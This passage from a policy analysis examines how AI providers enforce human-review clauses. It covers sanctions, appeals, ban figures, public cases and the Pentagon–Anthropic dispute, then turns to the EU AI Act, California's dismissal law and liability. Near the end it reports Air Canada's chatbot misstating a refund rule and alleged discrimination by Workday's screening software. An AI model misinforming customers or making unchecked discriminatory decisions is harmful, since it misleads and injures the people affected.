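None of the four providers lists a fine among its sanctions. A lender that skips human review can lose access to the model temporarily or permanently, so the severity of the penalty depends on how much that loss harms its business.

### From warning to termination

Anthropic may warn a customer, throttle its access (slow down or cap its requests), or limit, suspend or terminate that access as soon as it suspects a breach. On Azure, Microsoft first confirms the abuse, then usually lets the customer explain it or fix the problem and prevent a recurrence. Microsoft may suspend or end access if the customer does nothing, or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring. The customer has no right to a chance to respond, because the code leaves the loss of access to Microsoft's discretion.

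OpenAI also begins with a warning for some breaches, sometimes with a deadline, and may permanently close the account if the customer misses it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the severity of the breach, earlier breaches and legal requirements as factors in choosing a sanction. When a breach is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately, and it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. Google notifies the customer, and after repeated violations it may restrict the customer's use of generative AI or the whole Google account. For a small business that keeps its email and files with Google, losing access to the account might do more harm than losing access to the model.

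A warning is a better response than a ban when a lender lacks the required human reviewers. The lender can hire more loan officers, whereas a fraudster who gets a warning will probably hide the fraud better. A sudden ban would also delay loans for applicants who have done nothing wrong. But after a warning, the provider has to find out whether the lender hired anyone, and without an audit it can rely only on what the lender reports.

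Throttling could help here, although Anthropic doesn't propose it for this purpose. At ten minutes per file, the lender's three reviewers can properly read 108 files a day. If the provider capped the loan tool at 108 recommendations a day, the reviewers would have enough time for every file. They might still leave files unopened, but the lender could no longer blame the workload.

Sanctions can also affect people who have broken no rules. Anthropic bases its warnings to an API customer on how much violating behaviour it sees across the customer's entire account. If a software firm serves fifty lenders through one account, 45 of them could lose their loan tool because the other five were careless. That gives the firm a strong reason to check on its lenders.

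### How appeals work

A customer banned by Anthropic can appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form, and Anthropic's safeguards team can then investigate. If Anthropic has put a whole organisation on hold, a member whose own account is in good standing can request a review. Anthropic warns that replies currently take longer than normal. OpenAI puts an appeal link in its notice and asks why the customer thinks the decision was wrong, but it doesn't promise to restore the account. Google also provides an appeal link. Microsoft gives customers their main chance to respond before it imposes a sanction, and its description of the process includes no separate appeal afterwards.

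These appeal procedures suit disputes about what a customer typed. OpenAI, for example, asks for "relevant information about your account activity", which would include little about the loan officers. In a dispute about human review, the lender would have to send staff lists and approval records to show that its officers read the files. Such an appeal might fail because a careful lender kept poor records, or succeed because a careless one invented them.

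An applicant refused by a lender has no part in the appeal, though she can report a breach. OpenAI accepts reports from outsiders and says it will tell them, where appropriate, whether it acted. Microsoft, by contrast, asks its customers to report abuse through its portal, with evidence where possible. The applicant seldom has evidence and may not know which model the lender used.

### What the enforcement figures count

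Anthropic publishes half-yearly figures for the number of accounts it bans. The table combines the figures for late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), late 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and the latest period, which come from the July 2026 edition of its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). The percentages are calculated from the rounded totals.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
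|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals.

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods in the table, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic gives no reason for either change. It may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or become more willing to correct them. Some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period, so the success rates are approximate.

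The figures don't show how many bans were wrong, because about 96 per cent of banned users never appealed. If the 2026 success rate for appeals applied to all 11.4 million bans, 1.2 million would have been mistakes. That estimate is probably too high, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but some wrongly banned users will have opened an account elsewhere instead of appealing.

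Anthropic doesn't break down its total number of bans by rule, so readers can't tell how many developers, if any, lost access for lacking human review. The total covers breaches of its terms and its rules on supported countries as well as its Usage Policy. It also doesn't separate a person with a free chatbot account from a business with fifty lenders as customers. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft describe their enforcement procedures on the corresponding pages but give no count of oversight breaches.

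Anthropic publishes separate figures on child safety. It made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, and it distinguishes known images from newly detected ones. It could publish similar figures for human review, including how many developers it asked about their reviewers, how many had no reviewers and how many fixed the problem. Even a count of zero would be informative if Anthropic also said how many developers it had asked.

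### Four public cases

In January 2024, the political fundraising group We Deserve Better was supporting Dean Phillips's campaign against Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. It hired the start-up Delphi to build a bot that talked to voters in Phillips's voice. Spectrum News (2024) reported that OpenAI suspended Delphi's account for political campaigning and for impersonating someone without consent. Reuters' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Congressman Dean Phillips* (2024) called this the first time OpenAI had acted against what it saw as misuse of its tools in a political campaign.

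Shortly before the suspension, a Washington Post article had pointed out OpenAI's ban on campaigning. OpenAI accused the developer of "knowingly" breaking its rules, while Delphi said it had misunderstood them. The bot did tell people that it was an AI tool, but the ban on campaigning still applied. After the Post's questions, one of the group's founders asked Delphi to replace ChatGPT with open-source technology, according to Spectrum News. The bot stayed up until Delphi disabled it in response to the suspension. Delphi then banned political organisations from its platform, so the sanction also changed the rules for its other customers.

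The second case relates most closely to human oversight. An engineer known online as STS 3D connected a motorised rifle to OpenAI's voice service. In a video, he said they were under attack from the front left and front right and told it to "respond accordingly". The rifle then aimed at the walls and fired what appeared to be blanks. OpenAI cut off his access in 2025. Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* quotes OpenAI's two grounds: the ban on developing or using weapons, and a ban on automating "certain systems that can affect personal safety".

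The second ground resembles an oversight rule because it concerns what a machine does by itself. The engineer chose when the rifle should fire and roughly in which direction, and the system did the rest. But OpenAI didn't say that his commands gave him too little control, and its weapons ban would have applied even if he had approved every shot.

OpenAI said it had "proactively identified" the breach before the magazine Futurism asked about it. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret*, the video had gone viral, so OpenAI may have learned of the rifle from the video rather than from its own traffic.

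In November 2025, researchers at the American consumer group PIRG tested Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. The bear discussed sexual fetishes and explained how to find and light matches. OpenAI suspended FoloToy after PIRG published its report. *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (Veltman, 2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that its policies forbid exploiting, endangering or sexualising minors, and that it monitors its API to enforce them. OpenAI may have already detected problems itself, but the public account begins with PIRG's tests.

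The suspension seems to have been short. AFP reported, citing FoloToy's website, that the bear had moved to a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. FoloToy resumed sales after what it called a "full week" of review and testing. By late November, customers could choose OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 models for the bear, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*. Neither company confirmed to Landymore that OpenAI had restored access. If it had, FoloToy lost access for a week or two and used Coze in the meantime.

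Microsoft's case involved a much larger customer, and the breach at issue was mass surveillance of civilians. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian published allegations about how a unit of the Israeli military used Microsoft's services. On 25 September, Microsoft's vice chair and president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft had found evidence supporting elements of the reporting, including details of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, according to The National's *Microsoft disables services to unit in Israel's Ministry of Defence* (2025). The Associated Press, which had also investigated the Israeli military's use of Azure, described the decision in a story in SecurityWeek as an effort to enforce Microsoft's terms of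 service.

Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*. Microsoft could see how much storage the ministry used but needed outsiders to find out what the unit was doing with it. The sanction also had limits. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces a Guardian passage in which intelligence sources said the unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions about the plan.

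No provider in these four cases gave missing human review as its reason. Journalists or campaigners exposed three of the breaches, and the engineer published the fourth himself. PIRG could buy a bear and talk to it, and anyone could watch the rifle fire. Missing review is harder for outsiders to expose because a refusal letter looks the same whether or not a loan officer read the file. Exposing the careless lender would probably require a source inside it, such as an officer who had watched the software send the letters.

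### When compliance pays

Suppose a developer would spend $400,000 a year on human review and would lose $5 million if the provider cut it off. On these figures alone, review saves money only if skipping it carries a more than 8 per cent yearly risk of being cut off ($400,000 ÷ $5,000,000 = 0.08). The expected loss from skipping review is $250,000 a year at a 5 per cent risk, which is less than the cost of review, and $500,000 at a 10 per cent risk, which is more.

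A developer's risk of being cut off for a breach is the chance that the provider discovers the breach multiplied by the chance that it then ends the developer's access. A provider that discovers 20 per cent of breaches and cuts off 25 per cent of the developers responsible creates a risk of 5 per cent. To raise the risk to 8 per cent without discovering more breaches, it would have to cut off 40 per cent of those developers.

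The threshold also depends on how much the developer really loses:

| Cost of losing access | Yearly risk above which review pays |
|---|---|
| $5 million | 8% |
| $2 million | 20% |
| $500,000 | 80% |
| $300,000 | None: review costs more than certain loss of access |

FoloToy's experience suggests that the lower rows matter. A developer that can switch to another model within days loses far less than one that has to rebuild its product. A short suspension also harms a developer less than a permanent ban, so a provider that restores access quickly weakens its own threat.

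Developers with good reviewers can still lose access if the provider makes a mistake, so reviewers can reduce the risk of being cut off but not remove it. If that risk is 10 per cent without reviewers and 3 per cent with them, hiring them lowers it by 7 percentage points. That reduction is worth $350,000, which is less than the reviewers cost. If the provider judges only by traffic, and the traffic is the same with and without review, hiring reviewers doesn't lower the risk at all, and harsher penalties don't change that.

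Warnings weaken the incentive further. If the provider always warns first and allows time to hire reviewers, a developer can save $400,000 a year until it is warned, then hire them without penalty. With a 10 per cent chance of a warning each year, it will wait ten years on average and save about $4 million. A provider could prevent this by allowing time to comply only when the developer made an honest mistake. Microsoft already makes an exception for severe abuse, and it could treat a false statement about reviewers as severe.

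The provider may hesitate to ban the developer because it would lose income, perhaps $1 million a year, and might lose the customer to a competitor. The applicants who benefit from a ban aren't the provider's customers and will probably never learn about it. Publicity gives the provider a stronger reason to act. Keeping FoloToy as a customer in the week of PIRG's report would have damaged OpenAI's reputation far more than losing it. This may partly explain why the public cases came so soon after news reports.

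Many developers would pay for human review even without a threat from the provider, because the law requires it or because bad decisions cost them money. The threat matters most for developers who see no other reason to check, whose behavior the oversight duty is meant to change.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) penalised its provider Anthropic. The two had signed a contract in July 2025 that made Claude the first of the most advanced AI models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon later demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The weapons restriction is a form of human oversight where a mistake can kill.

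According to ConductAtlas, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that it had until that Friday to open Claude to unrestricted military use. If it refused, he would invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence. Anthropic publicly refused. On 27 February, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk to national security. ConductAtlas reports that the government had never before used the law behind this designation against an American company. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

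The threats to compel Anthropic to supply Claude and to label Claude a risk are hard to reconcile, since the first suggests that the military badly needed Claude. The label would make more sense if the risk was depending on a company that might refuse a task, which is close to the Pentagon's complaint as ConductAtlas describes it.

There is a serious argument that Congress should decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should either accept every lawful use or not sell to the military. Unlike a software company, a government answers to voters and courts for how it uses force. Commanders also can't rely on a tool in their plans if its maker may object halfway through an operation.

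Anthropic also has a good argument. A company that knows where its model fails can reasonably refuse to let it choose whom to kill, just as a drug maker may refuse to supply a medicine for a use it considers unsafe. The Pentagon could still buy from someone else, which answers much of the complaint about dependence. But that doesn't justify the designation, which also put pressure on defence contractors that used Claude. Declining to renew a contract would have protected the military from an unreliable supplier without affecting those contractors.

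On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the designation in a federal court in Northern California and the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, acting in a personal capacity. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the designation and ruled that it violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process.

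ConductAtlas concludes from this that maintaining AI safety guardrails is protected speech. One trial judge's ruling can't establish that much, and the timeline, which ends on 26 March, lists no decision from the court in Washington. A ruling against punishing a supplier for its rules also doesn't require the government to follow them, and the Pentagon could still decline to buy Claude.

The dispute shows that enforcement depends heavily on which side would lose less by ending the relationship. The timeline records no accusation that the Pentagon had broken the policy, so Anthropic had no breach to punish. It was defending the rule itself, at a cost that ConductAtlas puts at more than $200 million in government contracts. A lender that objected to human review would have no comparable way to hurt Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal also covered only its own model, and the military had other suppliers.

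OpenAI reached an agreement with the department. ConductAtlas describes it as the same contract that Anthropic lost, with guardrails that OpenAI claimed were identical, and asks whether OpenAI will enforce them consistently. OpenAI told Amnesty that, besides keeping its own staff in the loop, it planned technical guardrails to refuse, limit or redirect prohibited requests.

These measures could reduce the need for punishment afterwards. If a model refuses to compile files on American citizens, that use stops at once, and OpenAI wouldn't have to threaten to cut off an army's access. The measures are less effective at ensuring human judgement, because a request to assess a target may look the same to the model whether an officer or a machine will act on the answer. OpenAI's staff might know the difference if the department lets them see what happens next, but they would still have to object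 to the plans of one of their employer's most powerful customers.

Both companies' rules for governments now allow negotiation. OpenAI must approve national security uses, and its requirement for human judgement also covers the use of force. Anthropic's general policy still bans the use of its models for targeting and fire control, but the company may agree different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the contract and its safeguards adequate. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing those contracts, so the public may not learn what human control a particular agency has promised to keep.

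## The legal force of the duty and responsibility for failures

A provider can cut off a lender that neglects human oversight, but that doesn't compensate anyone or make the lender hire loan officers. The provider would have to go to court for either remedy. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) reports that no model maker had yet tried to enforce its terms through damages or a court order, and that the companies had only suspended some accounts. A lawyer judging whether an oversight clause would hold up therefore has to reason from how courts treat similar promises.

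### Suing over an oversight clause

The court would first need to know that the lender agreed to the code. American courts generally enforce terms that a customer has to click to accept, but not terms that a company only posts on its site. A lender that signed a business agreement naming the code can hardly deny accepting it. It might have a better objection to a later version. A court would probably let Microsoft clarify its rules during a subscription, but might hesitate to enforce an update that required 31 more staff.

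Vague wording makes a clause harder to apply but not worthless. Microsoft requires customers to follow its code "in good faith" and to add some safeguards "as appropriate", and judges are used to applying such standards. A lender whose software mails every refusal without anyone reading it first lacks appropriate oversight under any interpretation. The lender with three officers and 54 seconds per file is a harder case. That lender could call a witness from another bank to testify that such staffing is normal, and argue that it honestly tried to comply. If the court found two reasonable interpretations, it might prefer the lender's because Microsoft wrote the clause, although courts are less willing to do this in disputes between large businesses.

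Anthropic's wording is less open to dispute. A court can check whether the officer could change the result and whether she saw the file before the letter went out. It would still have to decide what "meaningfully" requires, perhaps using the statutory tests of human involvement.

The provider would also have to prove that a breach was more likely than not. In the earlier detector example, a flagged developer had a 40 per cent chance of having no reviewers, which would not meet that standard. A lawsuit would let the provider demand the lender's staff lists, approval logs and internal emails, but the provider would need some evidence to start the case and would be suing a paying customer.

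The biggest difficulty for a provider claiming damages is proving loss. Damages for breach of contract normally put the claimant where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If the lender pays the provider £60,000 a year, it would have paid the same had it employed 34 reviewers instead of three, so the provider has lost nothing. The lender has saved £1.24 million a year on staff, but a court would not usually make it hand over those savings.

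The provider might suffer a real loss if a newspaper exposed the unread refusals and blamed the model. Henderson and Lemley discuss a similar case, in which OpenAI sues the people behind a disinformation campaign after headlines criticise the company for its role. They think OpenAI could argue that it was protecting its business from harm. A court would still have to put a figure on the damage, which they expect to be hard when a customer uses a model's output in ways the company dislikes.

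To avoid this problem, the provider could write a fixed sum into the contract, such as £50,000 for each month without reviewers. English and American courts may refuse to enforce such a sum if it is out of proportion to what it protects. The provider could also ask a court to order the hiring of reviewers, but judges are reluctant to make orders that they would have to supervise for months.

The applicant has even less chance of enforcing the clause, because a contract generally gives rights only to the people who made it. Anthropic writes that its high-risk requirements "are meant to protect individuals", which gives her an argument. English and American law sometimes let an outsider enforce a contract made for her benefit, though businesses often rule this out in the contract. She would also have to show that a review would have changed the result. If reviewers catch 40 per cent of wrong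 refusals, an applicant who knows only that average probably can't show this. The woman back from maternity leave has better evidence, since an officer who read her payslips properly would have seen her full salary.

### Henderson and Lemley's argument and hosted models

Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, base much of their argument on copyright. A company that owns the copyright in a work can sue people who copy it outside the terms of a licence. But automated training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the model generates the outputs. Under American law, both may have too little human authorship to be copyrighted, so the company may have no copyright to license.

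The company can rely on contract instead, but copyright law may block that claim too. Federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would give a company similar control over copying, though courts disagree about how far this goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court held that copyright law did not override a simple contract between two parties, because the contract was different enough from copyright. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms. In 2024 a California judge, William Alsup, went further and rejected claims by the social network X against a company that had collected public posts, because X's terms would have created a private copyright system.

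Other laws do little to enforce the duty. In 2021, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that people do not break the federal hacking law merely by misusing a system they are allowed to enter. A lender that is allowed to use a model therefore does not break that law merely by skipping human review.

Henderson and Lemley are less pessimistic about rules on responsible use than about bans on competing with the model maker. They write that a court could see a rule against unauthorised professional advice as protecting public safety, since it doesn't control copying. The same reasoning supports enforcing an oversight clause, because the lender may copy the recommendation freely provided that an officer reviews it. Alsup also distinguished X's mass terms from a negotiated contract between two sophisticated parties, and some large lenders have contracts of that kind.

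Their argument has very different consequences for a hosted model, which runs on the provider's or a cloud company's computers, and for one that the lender has downloaded:

| Step in the argument | Hosted model | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| No copyright in weights or outputs | Matters little, because the provider controls access | May leave the licence with nothing to enforce |
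| The user never agreed to the terms | Unlikely for a business customer | Possible if someone else shared the model without its terms |
| Copyright law overrides the contract | Unlikely for a clause about review | Unlikely for a clause about review |
| The contract doesn't bind outsiders | A problem when a software firm resells the tool | A problem whenever someone passes the model on |
| The provider can't prove a loss | A problem if it wants damages | A problem if it wants damages |
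| The provider can't stop the use itself | Does not apply | Applies |

Most of the argument therefore has little effect on the four providers' hosted services. Henderson and Lemley accept this, noting that a company that keeps its weights private can revoke access at any time. It doesn't need to prove a loss to do so.

The more likely lawsuit over a hosted model is one brought by a lender that has lost access. The provider would then have to show that the contract allowed the suspension. Microsoft's code gives it "sole discretion", but its Product Terms refer to a "reasonable basis to believe" that the customer has broken the rules. A lender could argue that the stricter wording should apply, and might have a good case if Microsoft had acted on a statistical flag alone.

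A clause can also influence companies that never expect to be sued. Business customers may follow terms to avoid an expensive case, even one they would probably win. Henderson and Lemley also cite the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep to a contract even if the law wouldn't enforce it. A lender's compliance officer who reads "qualified human-in-the-loop" may insist on human reviewers without considering how the provider would prove damages.

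Henderson and Lemley would still prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI to restrict. They argue that providers have more reason to enforce terms against competitors than terms that protect the public. This seems right for human review, since a provider earns fees from a lender that neglects review but may lose income to a rival that trains on its outputs. OpenAI's November 2026 policy devotes considerably more space to that kind of training than to human review. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses reforms that would void problematic terms and penalise companies for accumulating unenforceable ones. Legislators who adopted these reforms would need to allow oversight clauses, which restrict the customer mainly for other people's benefit.

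### Who has which duty under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the "provider" of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it, and the "deployer", the organisation that uses it, must assign people to do so. The Act defines a provider as the business that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. For the loan tool, the software firm would have to build a screen that shows the evidence and lets an officer override the result, and the lender would have to employ enough capable officers to use it.

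A tool is high-risk under the EU AI Act if it assesses whether individuals are creditworthy. This category excludes fraud detection and loans to companies. Under Article 25, a business that didn't make a system can still become its provider, for example by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially changing one, or giving a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose.

| Situation | The Act's provider | Who must supply the overseers |
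|---|---|---|
| A lender builds the tool for its own use | The lender | The lender |
| A software firm sells the tool to fifty lenders | The software firm | Each lender |
| A lender puts its own name on the firm's tool | The lender, though a contract may divide the duties differently | The lender |
| A lender's staff use a general assistant to score applicants | Probably the lender | The lender |

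In the last situation, a lender that thinks of itself as an ordinary customer of an office assistant could unknowingly take on duties to document the system, assess whether it meets the Act's requirements and design in human oversight. Whether the lender has changed the assistant's purpose may depend on how the company that provides the assistant describes that purpose.

Supplying the model does not by itself make the company behind it responsible for oversight of the loan tool in any of these situations. The company has separate duties as the maker of a general-purpose model, including informing developers of the model's capabilities and limits. The Act also lists the model's acceptable use policy among the things to document, but it doesn't require that policy to contain an oversight clause.

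National authorities have much stronger powers to investigate than a model company. They can demand documents and data, inspect premises without notice and, under strict conditions, obtain source code. For a bank, the authority is normally its financial supervisor, which already knows its lending business. The lender must keep the loan tool's automatic logs, generally for at least six months. However, these logs may not show who checked the results, because the Act specifically requires that only for certain biometric systems. The supervisor might therefore have to compare the logs with the staff rota to find out whether anyone was there to read the files.

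Breaking these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. A €15 million fine would equal about ten years of the lender's savings on reviewers. The Act also lets affected people complain to the authority, which would not need to show that it had lost money.

These high-risk duties are not yet in force. In July 2026, the EU adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including those for credit and employment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the legal news site National Law Review. The duties for systems built into products such as medical devices and machinery start on 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that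 the amendments give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a larger role in enforcement.

Until December 2027, European lenders' oversight duties come mainly from data protection law and the providers' codes. After that, a lender may have to satisfy both the Act and a code. Anthropic tells customers to follow local law where it conflicts with Anthropic's requirements or adds to them. But if the Act required less review than Anthropic's policy, the policy would still oblige the lender to carry out the stricter review.

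### California's rule on dismissals

California has a narrower law that gives more detail about what the reviewer must do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026. It bars employers from relying *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes the law less precisely, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

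According to an analysis written for the California Legislature before the final vote, the bill required the reviewer to investigate independently. She could use sources such as personnel files, the worker's output and interviews with witnesses. If she couldn't corroborate the system's result, or found it misleading, the employer couldn't use it to dismiss the worker.

Suppose a warehouse's software recommends firing a packer because his scanning rate has dropped by half. A manager who only looks at the same rate again hasn't corroborated the recommendation. If she speaks to his supervisor, she may learn that his scanner was broken for two weeks. Anthropic's policy also requires a qualified person to review a recommendation to dismiss someone, but it doesn't require the reviewer to look for evidence outside the system.

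Anthropic asks for more in other ways, since its policy also covers hiring and pay and applies no matter how heavily the employer relies on the system. HR Dive reported that Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill that also covered hiring and promotion, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even harmless tools.

The most important difference is who can enforce the duty. *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*, a note the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote before the bill became law, lists the state labor commissioner, public prosecutors and workers as enforcers. Employers would also have to give affected workers the human reviewer's contact details, so that workers could check whether there was a reviewer. The news site Allwork.Space reported while the bill was pending that its rules would take effect on 1 July 2027.

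The bill's civil penalty was only $500 per violation. If a proper investigation takes six hours at $50 an hour, it costs $300, so on those figures alone an employer saves money by skipping it unless it expects to pay the penalty more than 60 per cent of the time. Possible punitive damages and lawyers' fees make the risk much greater. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and potential penalties, Xinhua reports, while the state's labour federation sponsored it.

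### Who pays when something goes wrong

An oversight clause can affect how companies divide the cost of a mistake, but it can't take away an applicant's legal rights. If the loan tool discriminates against women who have been on maternity leave, a refused applicant may have a claim against the lender under equality law, whatever the lender agreed with its provider.

Between the lender and the provider, the clause mostly helps the provider. If the applicant sued both, the provider could argue that it had told the lender to review every recommendation and that the harm happened because the lender didn't. The applicant's lawyer could cite the same clause as evidence that the lender knew the tool needed checking. If the lender had also signed an indemnity, a promise to cover the provider's losses from such claims, it might have to pay the provider's legal bill.

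The clause protects the provider less if the provider knew about the fault. Suppose the provider's tests had shown that the model often treats maternity leave as a permanent loss of income, and the provider didn't tell customers. It could hardly expect the lender's officers to look for an error it hadn't disclosed. A court might then hold both companies partly responsible.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, prevents manufacturers from using a contract to exclude their liability to people who are physically injured. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive could help a worker hit by a warehouse cart with defective software, but not a borrower whose only loss is financial.

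Companies can also pass the duty on to their own staff. Baker Donelson advised businesses that build on AI models to update their internal policies so that professionals oversee certain outputs. The advice is sensible if the business also gives those professionals enough time. Otherwise, the officer with 54 seconds for each file is told in writing to be careful but has no more time to do so.

### The reviewer as a moral crumple zone

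That officer may become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator whom people blame for the failure of an automated system that the operator had little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the operator protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame, much as the front of a car protects the people inside by crumpling in a crash.

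Suppose a newspaper asks why the lender refused the woman back from maternity leave. The log shows that an officer opened the file and clicked "agree". The lender can say that its policy requires careful review, the software firm can say that its screen had an override button, and the provider can point to its code of conduct. All three statements may be true, but they leave out that the officer had 400 files that day and that the two payslips were at the end of this one.

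Under Anthropic's rule, the qualified person "remains responsible" for the decision. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since doctors and lawyers already answer for advice they give under their own names, and a reviewer who knows she is accountable may read more carefully. But Anthropic also makes the customer responsible for arranging the review and doesn't say what happens when the customer arranges it badly.

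The officer faces less legal risk than the word "responsible" suggests, because an employer normally has to pay for harm that its employees cause through mistakes in their work. But she may still lose her job, and a nurse or lawyer in the same position could lose a licence. The press and her next employer may also blame her, even though the law makes the lender pay.

The AI Act places more of the burden on the organisation, and California's dismissal law likewise places duties on the employer. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reproduces the governor's announcement of that law and another signed the same day. The second law protects clinicians' freedom to use their professional judgement when a hospital uses AI tools, and places duties on the tools' developers. A provider could follow the same approach by stating that the customer is responsible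 for a missed error unless the customer gave the reviewer the evidence, time and authority to catch it.

### How far developers should answer for failures

The best argument for making developers pay for failures is that they know their setting best and can often prevent harm at the lowest cost. A lender that pays for wrong decisions, for example, has a reason to give its loan officers better evidence and more time. A model company that had to pay for every customer's lending mistakes might refuse to serve lenders, or demand access to files it has no other reason to see.

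The defence is weaker when many developers share a fault. Suppose the fifty lenders all use a tool that misreads maternity pay. If each spends £60,000 a year on extra review to catch the error, the total is £3 million a year. If the software firm can correct the tool once for £200,000, it probably should. When the fault lies in the model, the model company may be the only one that can correct it. A lender's special knowledge justifies making it responsible for its own criteria and staffing, but not for a defect it could not have known about.

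A Canadian case supports placing responsibility on the business that deals with the public. Air Canada's website chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, although the airline's rules did not allow this. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars. The tribunal did not decide whether the airline could recover the money from whoever made the chatbot.

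The American case *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a company that supplies software to employers can also be liable. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and that its screening discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. He received one rejection at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after applying. Workday denies discriminating. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed him to pursue the claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it part of the work of rejecting candidates.

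That ruling decided only that the claim could go ahead. If courts accept the argument, a software firm that sells a loan tool to fifty lenders could face similar claims alongside them. The model company would be harder to hold liable, since it has no direct relationship with the lenders and may not know they exist.
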